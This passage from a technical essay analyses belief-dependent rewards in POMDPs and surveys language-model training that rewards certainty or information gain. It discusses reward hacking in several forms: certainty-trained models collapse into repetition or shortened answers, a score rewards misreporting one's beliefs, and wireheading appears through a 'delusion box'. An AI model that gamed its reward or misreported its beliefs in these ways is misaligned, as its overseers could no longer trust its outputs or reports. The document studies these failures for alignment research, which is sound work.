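where each α is a list of numbers, one per state, and Γ is the set of these lists. The conversion creates one prediction for each α and gives it a reward of α(s) in state s. The paper proves that every policy then has the same expected total reward as before, provided the agent always adds the prediction it expects most from. It also proves the result in the other direction, from POMDP-IR to ρ-POMDP. The proof depends on the fact that predictions change nothing else. The agent can choose its prediction for the immediate reward and its ordinary action for the future:

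Vₙ(b) = max over α of Σₛ b(s) α(s) + maxₐ Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) Vₙ₋₁(b^{a,o})

The first term is ρ(b), so this is the value equation of the original problem, here without discounting. The split also keeps the calculation manageable because the two choices can be made separately. There are 45 ways to choose two cameras out of ten and 100 possible locations for a person, so making the choices jointly would mean considering 4,500 pairs of actions.

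Negative entropy is curved, so a finite set of predictions can only approximate it. The paper's example uses tangents at beliefs of 0.3 and 0.7, which give a reward of −0.35 for a correct prediction and −1.21 for a wrong one. These are very nearly ln 0.7 and ln 0.3. Satsangi and colleagues reduce the error by adding more predictions, including one that gives the same reward whichever state is true. In effect this lets the agent answer "don't know". For the 75% sensor, the choice of predictions makes a large difference to what a look is worth:

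| Predictions available | Gain from the first look | Gain from a second look |
|---|---|---|
| Left and right, from tangents at 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.212 | 0 |
| The same, plus "don't know" | 0.125 | 0.033 |
| Exact negative entropy | 0.131 | 0.099 |

An analyst who used only two predictions would wrongly conclude that an agent rewarded for negative entropy has no reason to look twice.

The larger drawback is that the rewrite needs prediction actions, which the environment may not contain. Araya-López and colleagues mention medical diagnosis, where a designer can reward a final "best guess" about the patient's illness. That guess is a real action with consequences. In the version of the running example where the episode ends when the agent stops, the agent never names a side. An analyst can still use POMDP-IR to calculate what a certainty-seeking agent would do, but only by inventing an action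 and a payoff that the environment doesn't contain. The theorem connects two different decision problems and doesn't show that two rewards are interchangeable within one of them.

In surveillance, the robot's human users make the missing decision. The prediction then substitutes for that decision, and the robot's reward for certainty substitutes for the users' payoff.

The equivalence can also fail when several agents gather the information. Lauri and Oliehoek (2020), in *Multi-agent active perception with prediction rewards*, study teams that pool their observations only after the task is over. They replace a reward on the pooled belief with a reward for the agents' individual predictions, and prove a bound on the lost value and a condition under which none is lost. In the running example, a loss can arise because each agent has to predict from its own reading alone. If two agents take one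 look each, their pooled belief has an average negative entropy of −0.463, compared with −0.562 for a belief based on one reading.

### Rewards that no prediction can reproduce

Rewarding predictions can't reproduce a belief-dependent reward that isn't convex. Each prediction's expected reward is linear in the agent's belief, and the maximum of several linear functions is always convex. Thomas and colleagues give the example of limiting what an adversary learns. Rewarding uncertainty would require an opponent who shares the agent's belief and makes the guess, with the agent losing whenever the opponent is right.

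Rewards for passing a certainty threshold also fall outside the equivalence, and they can make an agent refuse information even when looking carries no penalty. Suppose the agent receives 1 if it assigns more than 0.8 probability to either of two hypotheses when it stops, and it currently assigns 0.9 to one of them. One more look would raise that belief to 0.964 with probability 0.7 and lower it to 0.75 with probability 0.3. Looking would therefore reduce its expected reward from 1 to 0.7, so it declines.

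A state-based reward can produce similar behavior, but without the refusal to look. Suppose the agent receives 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for not answering. It will answer only if it is more than 80% sure. When it is 90% sure, its expected reward from answering is 0.5. Looking first carries no penalty and raises the expected reward to 0.575, so the agent looks.

A rule that depends on beliefs can have the same effect as a belief-dependent reward. *Information Avoidance and Overvaluation in Sequential Decision Making under Epistemic Constraints* (2021) considers a regulation that requires costly maintenance once the estimated probability that a structure will fail passes a set limit. If the estimate is just below the limit, an owner willing to accept a higher risk may prefer not to inspect. In an ordinary POMDP, free information with no side effects can't lower the optimal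 expected reward, because the agent can always ignore it. A state-based reward therefore has difficulty explaining an agent that reliably declines such information.

### Scoring an honest report

Instead of naming a side, the agent could report a probability for each one. A scoring rule gives the report q a score S(q, s) once the true state s is known. The rule is proper if the agent can't expect to do better than by reporting its actual belief. For the logarithmic score, ln q(s), the expected score is

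Σₛ b(s) ln q(s) = −H(b) − D(b‖q)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the belief from the report. This is zero when they are the same and positive otherwise, so an honest report does best, with an expected score of −H(b).

Other convex rewards work in the same way. *Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts* sets out the general correspondence between strictly proper scoring rules and strictly convex functions of the belief. The score is the height of the function's tangent at the reported belief q, measured at the point where the true state s is certain. For negative entropy this height is ln q(s), which is why the two tangents above gave almost exactly ln 0.7 and ln 0.3. For the sum of squared probabilities it is 2q(s) − Σ q², the quadratic score. A proper scoring rule is in effect a POMDP-IR with a separate prediction for every possible probability, so the conversion is exact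 for curved rewards, but the agent needs infinitely many actions.

Information gain can also be rewritten this way. Without discounting, rewarding it is the same as giving a logarithmic score to one honest report of the agent's beliefs at the end, plus a constant.

Some scores reward an agent for misreporting its beliefs. Suppose the score is the probability the agent reported for the true state. If there are two possible states and the agent believes one has probability 0.75, it expects a score of 0.625 from reporting honestly and 0.75 from claiming certainty. Its reports will always be extreme, and an analyst who took them as its beliefs would think it was far more certain than it is.

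Under a proper score, an agent that wants accurate reports plans like one that wants certainty, unless it expects its future beliefs to be wrong. Suppose an agent knows that a new sensor is right 60% of the time, but also knows that it will later treat each reading as 90% accurate. If its belief is now 0.5, a reading would move it to 0.9 in favor of whichever state the reading indicates. A certainty-seeking agent would want the reading because negative entropy would rise by 0.368, but an accuracy-seeking agent would avoid it because the expected logarithmic score, judged by what it knows now, would fall by 0.291. The two agents differ in this way whenever the sensor's true accuracy is below about 73%.

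### Utilities computed from a model of the world

Hibbard's own proposal can look like a reward for certainty. He wanted to prevent agents from using a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent choose its own observations. An agent with an observation-based reward has an obvious use for one. Hibbard's agent instead learns a model q of its environment and calculates utility from the hidden states of that model:

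u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z)

Here z is a possible history of the model's internal states, and u_q(h, z) is the utility if z is what happened. The agent uses its beliefs only as weights in an average of these utilities, so that average is linear in the belief, like the expected value of a state-based reward.

In one of Hibbard's examples, three on/off variables run through a cycle of seven combinations, with a 1% chance at each step that the pattern breaks. The agent observes two of the variables and receives 1 whenever its action matches the third. It can also overwrite its own observations, but Hibbard proves that it won't, because doing so would make its guesses about the hidden variable less accurate.

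This agent keeps its sensors clear and tracks the hidden variable only because its utility depends on the match, though from outside it looks as if it wants certainty. If its utility were instead 1 whenever the hidden variable is on, the agent would have no reason to protect its sensors, because it can't affect the variable and observing it would no longer raise expected utility. An agent rewarded for certainty about the variable would still have a reason to protect them.

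Everitt and colleagues discuss this proposal under the name "belief-based rewards", and their definition allows any function of the agent's belief state, linear or not, so an analyst has to check the formula. They also point out that one model might store 90% confidence in a state as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9), so a reward that reads these numbers directly could reverse its meaning when the model changes, which can give an agent a reason to protect its model. A reward for being on the right-hand side would reverse, but negative entropy would not, because it is the same for both encodings.

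The approach also depends on the model being correct. Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013) gives the example of mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. An agent that cares about the world has a reason to correct such a mistake, since it will lose something it values if it doesn't, but an agent that cares only about certainty has no reason to if it is already sure.

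### When an analyst needs a belief-dependent reward

The analyst can test a state-based replacement by writing it down and checking whether the agent is in the situation it describes. Replacing the largest probability requires the agent to make a guess that is rewarded when correct, and replacing negative entropy requires it to make a report that somebody scores. A state-based reward is sufficient if the reward from an actual guess, report or later decision is large enough to explain why the agent gathers information. The analyst needs a belief-dependent candidate if there is no such action, if its reward is too small, or if the agent's behaviour suggests a reward that isn't convex, such as when it refuses information it could get without penalty.

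A calculation by Cooper and Velasquez helps to judge whether the payoff is large enough. They consider an agent that takes one look and then commits to an answer, and ask how much weight w it must put on information gain for the look to be worthwhile:

w = (cost of the look − expected gain in payoff) / information gain

In the running example, the threshold is (0.05 − 0.25) / 0.131, or −1.53. A negative threshold means that the agent should look even if it puts no weight on information, so looking is not evidence that it puts any weight there. If the reward for naming the correct side is only 0.1, the threshold rises to 0.19. Planning further ahead wouldn't make looking worthwhile for that reward alone, because even perfect knowledge would add only 0.05, which equals the penalty for a single look. In one of Cooper and Velasquez's test environments, the threshold was 0.60, and an agent with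 a weight of 1 on information gathered more of it than was best for its task.

If the agent never names a side, it cannot use the information, and the threshold is 0.05 / 0.131, or 0.38. In that case, a reward that depends on which side is correct cannot explain a deliberate look. A reward for the display still can, so the analyst has to keep it as an alternative to the belief-dependent reward.

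## Training that rewards a model for certainty or for gaining information

When an agent deliberately gathers information it can't use, one possible explanation is a belief-dependent reward. That explanation is more plausible if the agent was trained with such a reward, as some language models now are. Some of these rewards depend on how sure a model is of its own output, and others on how much it learns by asking questions, searching or reading. In their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) list certainty among the signals that developers use when people can't check every answer. They warn that a training signal becomes easier to exploit as it depends less on independent evidence.

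### Rewards for being sure of the next token

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method in which the model produces a group of answers to each problem. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides by the standard deviation, and makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely. The reward usually comes from comparing an answer with a known solution or from running tests on code. A certainty reward replaces that check with a number calculated from the model's own probabilities.

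In the formulas below, an answer has T tokens, pₜ is the model's probability distribution for token t, yₜ is the token it chose, and U is the uniform distribution over the model's vocabulary. The last three columns give the reward for a single token in a vocabulary of two, when the model gives its chosen token a probability of 0.5, 0.9 or 0.99.

| Reward | Formula | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
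| Self-certainty | (1/T) Σₜ D(U‖pₜ) | 0 | 0.511 | 1.614 |
| Token-level entropy | −(1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ) | −0.693 | −0.325 | −0.056 |
| Trajectory-level entropy | (1/T) Σₜ ln pₜ(yₜ) | −0.693 | −0.105 | −0.010 |
| Sequence probability | Πₜ pₜ(yₜ) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |

Self-certainty keeps growing as the model approaches complete certainty, while the other three have a maximum. It is the only reward in Intuitor, a training method that Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*. They used it to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 7,500 mathematics problems without the solutions. The model's accuracy on similar test problems rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% after training with GRPO, which used the solutions. On a test of reasoning about code, its accuracy rose from 23.6% to 41.6%, compared with 34.1% after GRPO.

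*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces RENT, a method that rewards a model for low token-level entropy. Another method, EM-RL, has used both this reward and the trajectory-level one. RENT raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five benchmarks from 50.2% to 57.7%. On most of these benchmarks, the model trained on the test problems themselves, without the answers. About a third of the gain may be unrelated to certainty, because rewarding the model only for using the expected answer format raised the average to 52.8%, and so did assigning rewards at random.

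The belief in all four formulas is about the model's own next token, not about the world. Training can also make the model surer without any evidence, because it changes the network that produces the probabilities. The agent at the noisy sensor can become surer only by taking readings, because Bayes' rule determines its belief.

### Performance rises, then falls

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, studied what happens when this kind of training continues. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems with each of five rewards: the four in the table and majority voting. Majority voting gives 1 to every answer that matches the most common one in the group and 0 to the rest. In a large group, its average is the probability of the model's most likely final answer, so it also rewards certainty, but about the whole answer.

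At first, training with majority voting matched or beat training with the known solutions on three sets of competition problems. As training continued, the majority-voting reward kept rising, but it agreed less with the true solutions, and test accuracy fell. He et al. tried different sampling temperatures, batch sizes, group sizes and penalties for moving away from the starting model, but performance eventually fell under nearly all of these settings. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

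Their explanation is that certainty rewards sharpen the preferences a model already has. Suppose training maximises the reward r minus a penalty, with weight κ, for moving away from the current distribution π₀. The best new distribution is then

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/κ)

With majority voting, r is 1 for the leading answer and 0 for the others, so moving all the way to this optimum multiplies the odds on the leading answer by e^(1/κ). If this factor is 3 and the leading answer starts with a probability of 0.6, its probability rises to 0.82 after one round and 0.93 after two. A reading from the 75% sensor also triples the odds on one side, but that reading is evidence about the state. Here the model's belief shifts by the same amount towards whichever answer was already ahead, without any new evidence. If that answer is wrong, the probability of a correct one falls from at most 0.4 to at most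 0.07 after two rounds.

Real training moves only part of the way in each round. He and colleagues prove that the probability of the most likely answer still approaches 1 if the same answer stays the most likely and every update raises its probability. They also extend the analysis to the other rewards.

They then trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, with trajectory-level entropy as the reward. In 22 cases, the model only became surer of its initial answer, whether or not that answer was correct. In the other three, two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. Training on one problem could still help with another. After training on six problems where the highest-reward answer was mostly wrong, the model solved two other problems that it had previously failed.

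The five rewards failed in different ways. Self-certainty and majority voting led to a slow decline, sequence probability led to ever shorter answers, and both entropy rewards led to repetition. A small example shows how the shortening and repetition arise. If an answer has ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, its sequence probability is 0.349, and cutting it to five tokens raises this to 0.590. If the model instead adds 100 repeated tokens with a probability of 0.999 each to the original answer, the sequence probability falls slightly, to 0.315, but the average log-probability rises from −0.105 to −0.010.

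Jin, Zhao and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (June 2026). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on programming problems with four certainty rewards, and compared the results with GRPO using real tests. With token-level entropy, the model's accuracy peaked at 16.6% after 30 steps, above the 15.4% that GRPO reached at step 100. With self-certainty, accuracy had fallen to 9.3% by step 200. Certainty rose for correct and incorrect solutions alike, which made it a worse guide to which ones were correct. Later training with real tests didn't fully repair the damage. Forty steps of GRPO brought the model to 15.1% after 50 steps of self-certainty training, but to only 12.0% after 105 steps.

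All four rewards in the code study are averages over tokens, which should remove the direct advantage of short answers. Yet the answers shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 within 100 steps, compared with about 5,300 under GRPO. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, however, rewarding self-certainty made Qwen2.5-3B's answers longer. Answer length is therefore a poor way to tell whether a model's training rewarded certainty.

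### Rewards for learning the correct answer

A model that can ask questions has a way to become surer by obtaining evidence. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, use the game of 20 Questions to train models with a method called ΔBelief-RL. The model asks yes-or-no questions about a secret word, and a larger model answers them. After each reply, the training program adds a short prompt about the secret and calculates bₜ, the probability that the model gives to the correct word. The reward for turn t is

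rₜ = r_end + λ max(ln bₜ − ln bₜ₋₁, 0) + r_p

Here r_end is the reward for winning the game, r_p penalizes repeated questions, bad formatting and extra turns, and λ sets the weight of the belief term. That term depends on both the model's belief and the true answer, so it is an accuracy reward.

In the noisy sensor example, suppose the true state is right and the starting belief in right is 0.5. A "right" reading raises that belief to 0.75, which changes its logarithm by 0.405. A "left" reading lowers it to 0.25, a change of −0.693. The average change is 0.75 × 0.405 − 0.25 × 0.693 = 0.131, which equals the information gain from the first look. But the formula replaces negative changes with zero, which raises the average to 0.304.

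Ignoring the losses also makes the total depend on the path the belief takes, not just on where it starts and ends. The readings "right, right" raise the belief from 0.5 to 0.9 and give a total of 0.588. The readings "right, left, right" raise it only to 0.75 but give 0.811, because the model receives credit twice for the rise from 0.5 to 0.75. A model could in principle earn more by losing confidence and regaining it, though the penalties and the limit of 20 turns discourage this. Training was more stable when the formula ignored the losses.

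A model with 4 billion parameters found the secret word in 13.3% of games before reinforcement learning, 24.4% after training with StarPO, which scores each game as a whole, and 33.7% after training with ΔBelief-RL. During training, ΔBelief-RL also reduced the number of questions, and of repeated questions, faster than StarPO. The belief term is added to the other rewards with a weight of λ. A λ of 0.1 gave the best results, and training collapsed at 0.5 or above.

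### Whose belief counts

Four other methods combine a reward for information with a reward for doing the task well. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) trains a model called InfoReasoner to search for documents before it answers. *ECHO* (Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy, 2026) trains a model to identify a secret number by asking about its properties. *CIGPO* (Dou, 2026) trains a model to choose which documents to read. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) presents CIGAsk, which trains a model to ask the user for clarification.

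| Method | What the information reward measures | Whose belief | Belief alone, or belief in the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ΔBelief-RL | Rise in the log-probability of the secret word after a reply | The model in training | Correct answer |
| InfoReasoner | Log-probability of the correct answer with the documents, minus that without them | The model in training | Correct answer |
| ECHO | Share of the remaining candidates that a reply rules out | An exact belief calculated from the game | Belief alone |
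| CIGPO | Rise in the log-probability of the correct answer after each document | A fixed reference model | Correct answer |
| CIGAsk | Log-probability of the correct answer with the user's reply, minus that without it | A fixed reference model | Correct answer |

The theory behind InfoReasoner uses an ordinary information-gain reward, which depends only on the model's belief. Hu and colleagues point out that such a reward could be positive when the model becomes confident in a wrong answer, so they train on the probability of the correct answer instead. To estimate it, they sample several answers, group those with the same meaning and add up the probabilities in each group.

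ECHO can safely use the belief alone, because truthful replies never rule out the secret number. Its reward is not quite information gain, since one question that cuts 100 candidates to 25 earns 0.75, while two questions that each halve the candidates earn 1.0 in total for the same fall in entropy. The model's prompt may also contain a summary of the remaining candidates. If it does, a reward for shortening this list would favour the same questions, so an observation-based reward would fit the model's behaviour as well as a belief-dependent one.

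CIGPO and CIGAsk use a fixed reference model so that the reward doesn't drift as the trained model changes. The reward can therefore be high even when the trained model learns almost nothing. Suppose the trained model already gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99, while the reference model gives it 0.5. A reply that raises the reference model's probability to 0.9 produces a reward of 0.588 nats, although the trained model's log-probability can rise by at most 0.010. An agent rewarded only for its own certainty would have little incentive to ask, but CIGAsk's information reward would still encourage the question.

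The information reward isn't always the main cause of the improvement. On seven question-answering benchmarks, the 3-billion-parameter InfoReasoner averaged 34.6%, compared with 29.9% without the information reward. Some of that difference may be noise, because the average rose and fell as the weight on the reward changed, with 30.4% at a weight of 0.8 and 32.0% at 1.0. With ECHO, the gain came from crediting each question separately. The model trained this way found the number in 45.3% of games, compared with 14.7% for a model trained with the same reward but with credit spread over the whole game.

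Dou reports that CIGPO raised a model's F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 0.252 to 0.518. GRPO without the information reward reached 0.430 and then collapsed to zero. By then, every answer had the wrong format and received the same penalty, so GRPO had no differences to learn from. Dou suggests that another reward that varied from turn to turn might have prevented the collapse just as well. Each method was trained only once, and using only two answers per group made identical rewards more likely.

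### Asking when the answer doesn't help

An agent that values information for its own sake should sometimes ask for it unnecessarily. Li and colleagues made the closest measurement of this when they tested CIGAsk on clear and ambiguous financial questions. The 7-billion-parameter model asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones. Before reinforcement learning, it never asked. Only 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous, so if the test set has the same proportion, about 61% of the model's requests for clarification were about clear questions.

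That doesn't mean the model has a preference for asking. It may have misjudged which questions were clear, or the reply may have helped it answer even a clear one. The training reward could also favor such requests. Asking about a clear question reduces the reward by 0.30, while the user's reply can add up to 0.60. Before GRPO rescales the two amounts, asking therefore increases the total reward whenever the reply raises the reference model's log-probability by more than 1 nat.

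Without the bonuses and penalties for when to ask, the model asked about far fewer of the ambiguous questions. Without the information reward, its answers after asking were worse. This suggests the information reward mainly helped the model learn what to ask, and the bonuses and penalties helped it learn when to ask. Li and colleagues report that the model didn't ask too much on single-turn question-answering benchmarks outside its training data, which is some evidence against a general preference for asking.

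A question can also be needless because its answer rules nothing out. The ECHO-trained model asked such questions on 18.6% of turns, compared with 39.2% for the model trained with credit spread over the whole game. But a low rate is consistent with either the goal of winning or the goal of gaining information, since a useless question serves neither. Nath and colleagues trained only with simulated partners, and warn that their models might ask real people too many questions.

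The ΔBelief-RL models also did well on new tasks, including identifying a city, solving a murder mystery, handling customer service problems and learning a user's preferences. Success in all of these depends on getting information, so the results show that the skill transfers. They don't show whether the models would ask questions even when the answers were useless.

### From a training reward to a goal

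The collapse studies show that training can increase a certainty reward while making the model worse at the task, by producing answers that developers would never have chosen. But GRPO makes some outputs more likely without requiring the model to represent the reward or plan to increase it. A model that has learned to repeat itself may have learned only that habit. To show that it wants certainty, the model would have to find another way to become certain when repetition no longer worked. The mathematics and code experiments didn't test this, because the models had nothing to look up and nobody to ask.

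Models that ask questions have such choices, but in their games the information also helped them win. A model whose goal is to win, one whose goal is to learn the secret, and one that has learned to ask good opening questions could all play much the same way.

The analyst can use the training reward to choose which candidates to include. After ΔBelief-RL training, nobody tells the model the correct answer, so a model that had adopted the belief term as a goal could only estimate it from its own belief. Without the rule that ignores losses, its estimate would be the information gain, which is 0.131 for a first look at the sensor. With that rule, the estimate would be 0.304. Both values are before scaling by λ. The analyst should test both versions, because the model might have learned either or neither.

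Knowing that training included such a reward also justifies a higher prior that the model has a corresponding goal. Suppose the prior for a goal about certainty rises from 1% to 20%, and the remaining 80% is on a goal of winning. The posterior will stay at 20% after any number of games in which the two goals predict the same choices. If training never rewarded certainty, the prior still shouldn't be zero, because such a goal could arise in other ways.

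## How a goal about certainty could arise when the training reward never mentions belief

Suppose a designer trains an agent at the noisy sensor using only the penalty for looking and the reward for naming the correct side. Neither depends on the agent's beliefs, but the agent might still come to value certainty. In training it nearly always becomes sure before it succeeds, so the training reward may not distinguish an agent that values only success from one that also values being sure. Training might even favour agents that place some value on information, because an agent that plans only a few steps ahead can get more reward if it does so.

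### When certainty comes before success

An agent that valued only certainty would do badly in this training, because it would have no reason to name the correct side once it had found it. Cooper and Velasquez built such an agent by removing the final payoffs from its objective, and it picked the right door in the tiger problem only 50.1% of the time. Training would quickly change that policy. The goal that could survive is a mixture, in which the agent wants to name the correct side and also puts a weight w on each nat of information it gains.

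A small enough weight w on information doesn't change what the agent does. With no weight on information, an agent that plans as far ahead as it needs to stops at a lead of two readings. Waiting for a lead of three would make it right 96% of the time instead of 90%, but the extra looks would reduce its average reward from 0.74 to 0.69. The longer wait also yields another 0.171 nats of information, so the agent prefers it only if 0.171w exceeds the 0.054 of reward it gives up, which requires a weight above 0.32. With any weight from 0 to 0.32, the agent makes the same choices and earns the same reward, so this training doesn't favor any weight in that range over another.

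More varied training would narrow the range of possible weights. If some episodes offered looks that reduced reward only very slightly and whose results didn't matter, an agent with a weight of 0.3 would lose reward by taking them, and training would lower the weight. But a designer who doesn't already suspect this goal has little reason to include such episodes.

### What a short-sighted planner gains

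An agent that plans only one look ahead expects no extra payoff from a second look, so it stops after the first. If the agent also values information at 0.8 per nat, the 0.099 nats from a second look are worth 0.079 to it, which exceeds the penalty of 0.05, so it looks again. Once one side leads by two readings, another look gains only 0.049 nats, worth 0.039, so the agent stops. With this weight, or any other between about 0.50 and 1.03, the agent follows the best plan exactly.

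The table gives the average training reward, which doesn't include the agent's own bonus for information.

| How far ahead the agent plans | No weight on information | Weight of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One look | 0.70 (stops after one look) | 0.74 (stops at a lead of two) |
| As far as it needs to | 0.74 (stops at a lead of two) | 0.69 (stops at a lead of three) |

The same weight helps the short-sighted agent and harms the far-sighted one. Planning two looks ahead is enough to find the best plan in this problem, so the bonus makes up for a single missing step of planning. The bonus also makes the two agents that earn 0.74 look alike to an observer.

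### Searching for the best reward

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, separate what a designer wants from the reward the agent pursues. The designer has a measure F of how well an agent's whole life went. The optimal reward is the one that leads a particular agent to the highest F on average over a range of environments:

r* = argmaxᵣ E[F(h)]

Here h is the history that results when the agent learns and acts using reward r. The reward r* need not equal the designer's own measure, and for a limited agent it often doesn't.

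In a foraging experiment by Singh and colleagues, a worm sits at the end of one of three dead-end corridors. When the agent eats it, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The agent can't see the worm until it reaches the right cell, and it plans as though its current observation were the full state, so it doesn't remember which corridors it has checked. With a reward only for eating, it got stuck and ate an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps. An agent that moved at random ate 60.5. The researchers then searched over combinations of a reward for eating and a reward for actions the agent hadn't taken recently. The best combination weighted eating at 0.147 and neglected actions at 0.989, and the agent ate 408.7 worms.

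This bonus depends on the agent's history, not on its beliefs, so an agent that already knew where the worm was could still collect the bonus by wandering. The experiment therefore shows that a limited agent can benefit from a reward for exploring, but it doesn't show that the agent can benefit from a reward for certainty.

The bonus's benefit also depends on how limited the agent is. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) made the worm visible and varied how many steps ahead the agent planned. The bonus didn't help an agent that didn't plan at all, or one that planned eight or more steps ahead, which was enough to reach the worm from anywhere. It helped agents between those extremes a great deal, sometimes as much as planning two more steps ahead. They also repeated the hidden-worm version with an added agent that tracked its belief and planned over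 it. That agent ate 0.115 worms per step without a bonus, compared with 0.075 for the limited agent with the best bonus. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits never needs a reward different from the designer's.

A bonus that really does depend on belief appears in Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2012), in *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent is uncertain how its environment works, and it plans as though it will learn nothing more. The bonus for taking action a in state s is

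β_R σ_R(s, a) + β_P √(Σₛ′ σ_P(s′ | s, a)²)

where each σ is the standard deviation of the agent's belief about a reward or a transition probability, and the two β's are constants. The bonus sends the agent to whatever it knows least about, and it tends to shrink as the agent learns. They prove that, with suitable constants, a version of this agent acts nearly optimally on all but a limited number of steps, with high probability. But the formula pays for uncertainty. A planner that foresaw its own learning could collect more of this bonus from uncertainty that took many attempts to remove, so the same reward could produce a different goal in a better planner.

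In these three papers, people chose the form of the bonus. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) let training find it. A recurrent neural network reads the agent's history and outputs a reward, and the agent learns from that reward alone. Over many lifetimes, training adjusts the network to increase the task reward the agent collects in a lifetime. In one environment, the goal has an invisible location that stays fixed for a lifetime of 200 episodes and changes in the next. A useful reward has to lead the agent to places it hasn't visited and, once it has found the goal, lead it back there. Zheng and colleagues found that a reward for seeking information can emerge when it helps with the task, although nobody specified one.

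Selection for reproductive success seems to have produced animals that value exploring in itself. Singh and colleagues describe experiments in which hungry rats explored unfamiliar spaces instead of eating, and crossed electrified grids to reach new ones. Exploration starts soon after birth and continues even when it doesn't lead to food, so most psychologists concluded that animals don't learn to value it merely as a way to get food.

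The reward network and the animal brain each contain a system that generates rewards, and an outer process changes that system. Most trained agents are not built with such a system. Ordinary training adjusts the policy directly, and whether the policy develops something like an internal reward is a separate question.

### Expected free energy and the weight on information

*Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* gives a theoretical reason to expect an information bonus to help. The paper considers a planner that updates its beliefs as it acts but plans as if it never will, and so ignores the benefit of future observations. Adding information gain to this planner's reward lowers an upper bound on how far it falls short of the best possible policy. The part of the bound due to missing information falls by a fraction (1 − γ)/(γR_max), where γ is the discount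 factor and R_max is the largest possible reward. With γ = 0.95 and R_max = 1, that is about 5%.

This support is modest because lowering an upper bound doesn't prove that the agent earns more. The proof also assumes that every relevant observation yields at least 2 nats, but the hidden side in the running example has only 0.693 nats of entropy in total. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* warns that the argument fails for a planner that foresees its belief updates. Such a planner already takes the usefulness of information into account, so the bonus may distract it from its task.

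Cooper and Velasquez study a planner of this far-sighted type, but with a short horizon. It chooses the action with the lowest expected free energy, G. For the running example, with c as the penalty for a look, their formulas are

G(look, b) = c − I(b, look) + Σₒ Pr(o | look, b) minₐ G(a, b^{look,o})

G(name a side, b) = −(expected payoff of naming it)

Reversing the signs gives V = −G. The value of a look is then −c, plus its information gain, plus the average value of the best action afterwards. This is the value equation of a ρ-POMDP whose reward adds information gain, in nats, with a weight of 1. The two problems therefore have the same solution over any finite horizon without discounting. Cooper and Velasquez extend the result to agents that move around between observations, provided neither moving nor observing changes the hidden state.

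The information bonus was tested on Tileworld, where an agent must find a target on a grid. Each scan divides the grid into two groups of cells and indicates the correct group with 80% accuracy, for a reward of −1. Choosing the right cell gives 10, and choosing a wrong one gives −50. On an 8×8 grid with a horizon of 2, the agent with the bonus found the target 66.5% of the time, compared with 2.5% for an agent that planned with the task reward alone. Three scans would raise the expected reward from a guess by about 2.9 but subtract 3, so an agent that can't plan much further ahead guesses at once. The same scans yield 0.58 nats of information, which is enough to make them worthwhile for an agent that gives the bonus a weight of 1.

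When the penalty for mistakes was small, the bonus made the agent look too often. In a two-state test with a 75% accurate sensor, the reward was 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong answer and −0.1 for each look. The agent with the bonus looked 5.55 times on average and earned 0.39, while the agent without it looked 3.22 times and earned 0.49. This test is the running example with every reward doubled and 1 then subtracted from the reward for the final answer. A bonus weight of 1 in the test is therefore equivalent to 0.5 in the running example, which is above the threshold of 0.32 and makes the agent wait for a lead of three.

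The weight depends on the scale of the rewards, so there is no reason to expect training to settle on 1. Cooper and Velasquez generated 100 two-state problems at random, and a weight of 1 came close to the highest achievable reward in only 9% of them at a horizon of one and 32% at a horizon of three. In their main experiments, weights near 1 earned the most reward, but weights between 20 and 200 gave the most correct answers. Training that rewards only correct answers and doesn't penalise looking could therefore favour a much stronger preference for information in a short-sighted agent.

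### Skill at finding out without valuing it

The argument so far assumes that the agent plans a few steps ahead and needs something to make up for the steps it can't see. But a trained network may not plan at all, and could instead store the rule "look until one side leads by two readings" as a habit. Training on the total reward of each episode can strengthen that rule directly, since looks that lead to correct answers get credit. The agent would then gather information as well as the best planner does, and a bonus for certainty would add nothing.

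A fixed bonus can also help in one task and hurt in another. In the experiments by Cooper and Velasquez, a weight of 20 led to more reward than a weight of 1 in the tiger problem, but in the two-state test it reduced the average reward from 0.39 to −0.16. An agent that learned when information was useful would do better across both tasks than one that always gave information the same value. Agents that plan further ahead also have less to gain from a fixed bonus.

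If a network has learned to assign a high value to being informed, that value may be a prediction of later reward. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell treat learning as a decision problem over the agent's own knowledge. They split the value of a situation into the value of the information the agent has gathered and the value it would have assigned to its physical state before gathering that information. An agent that estimates these values will rate some informed states highly even though it is rewarded only for the task.

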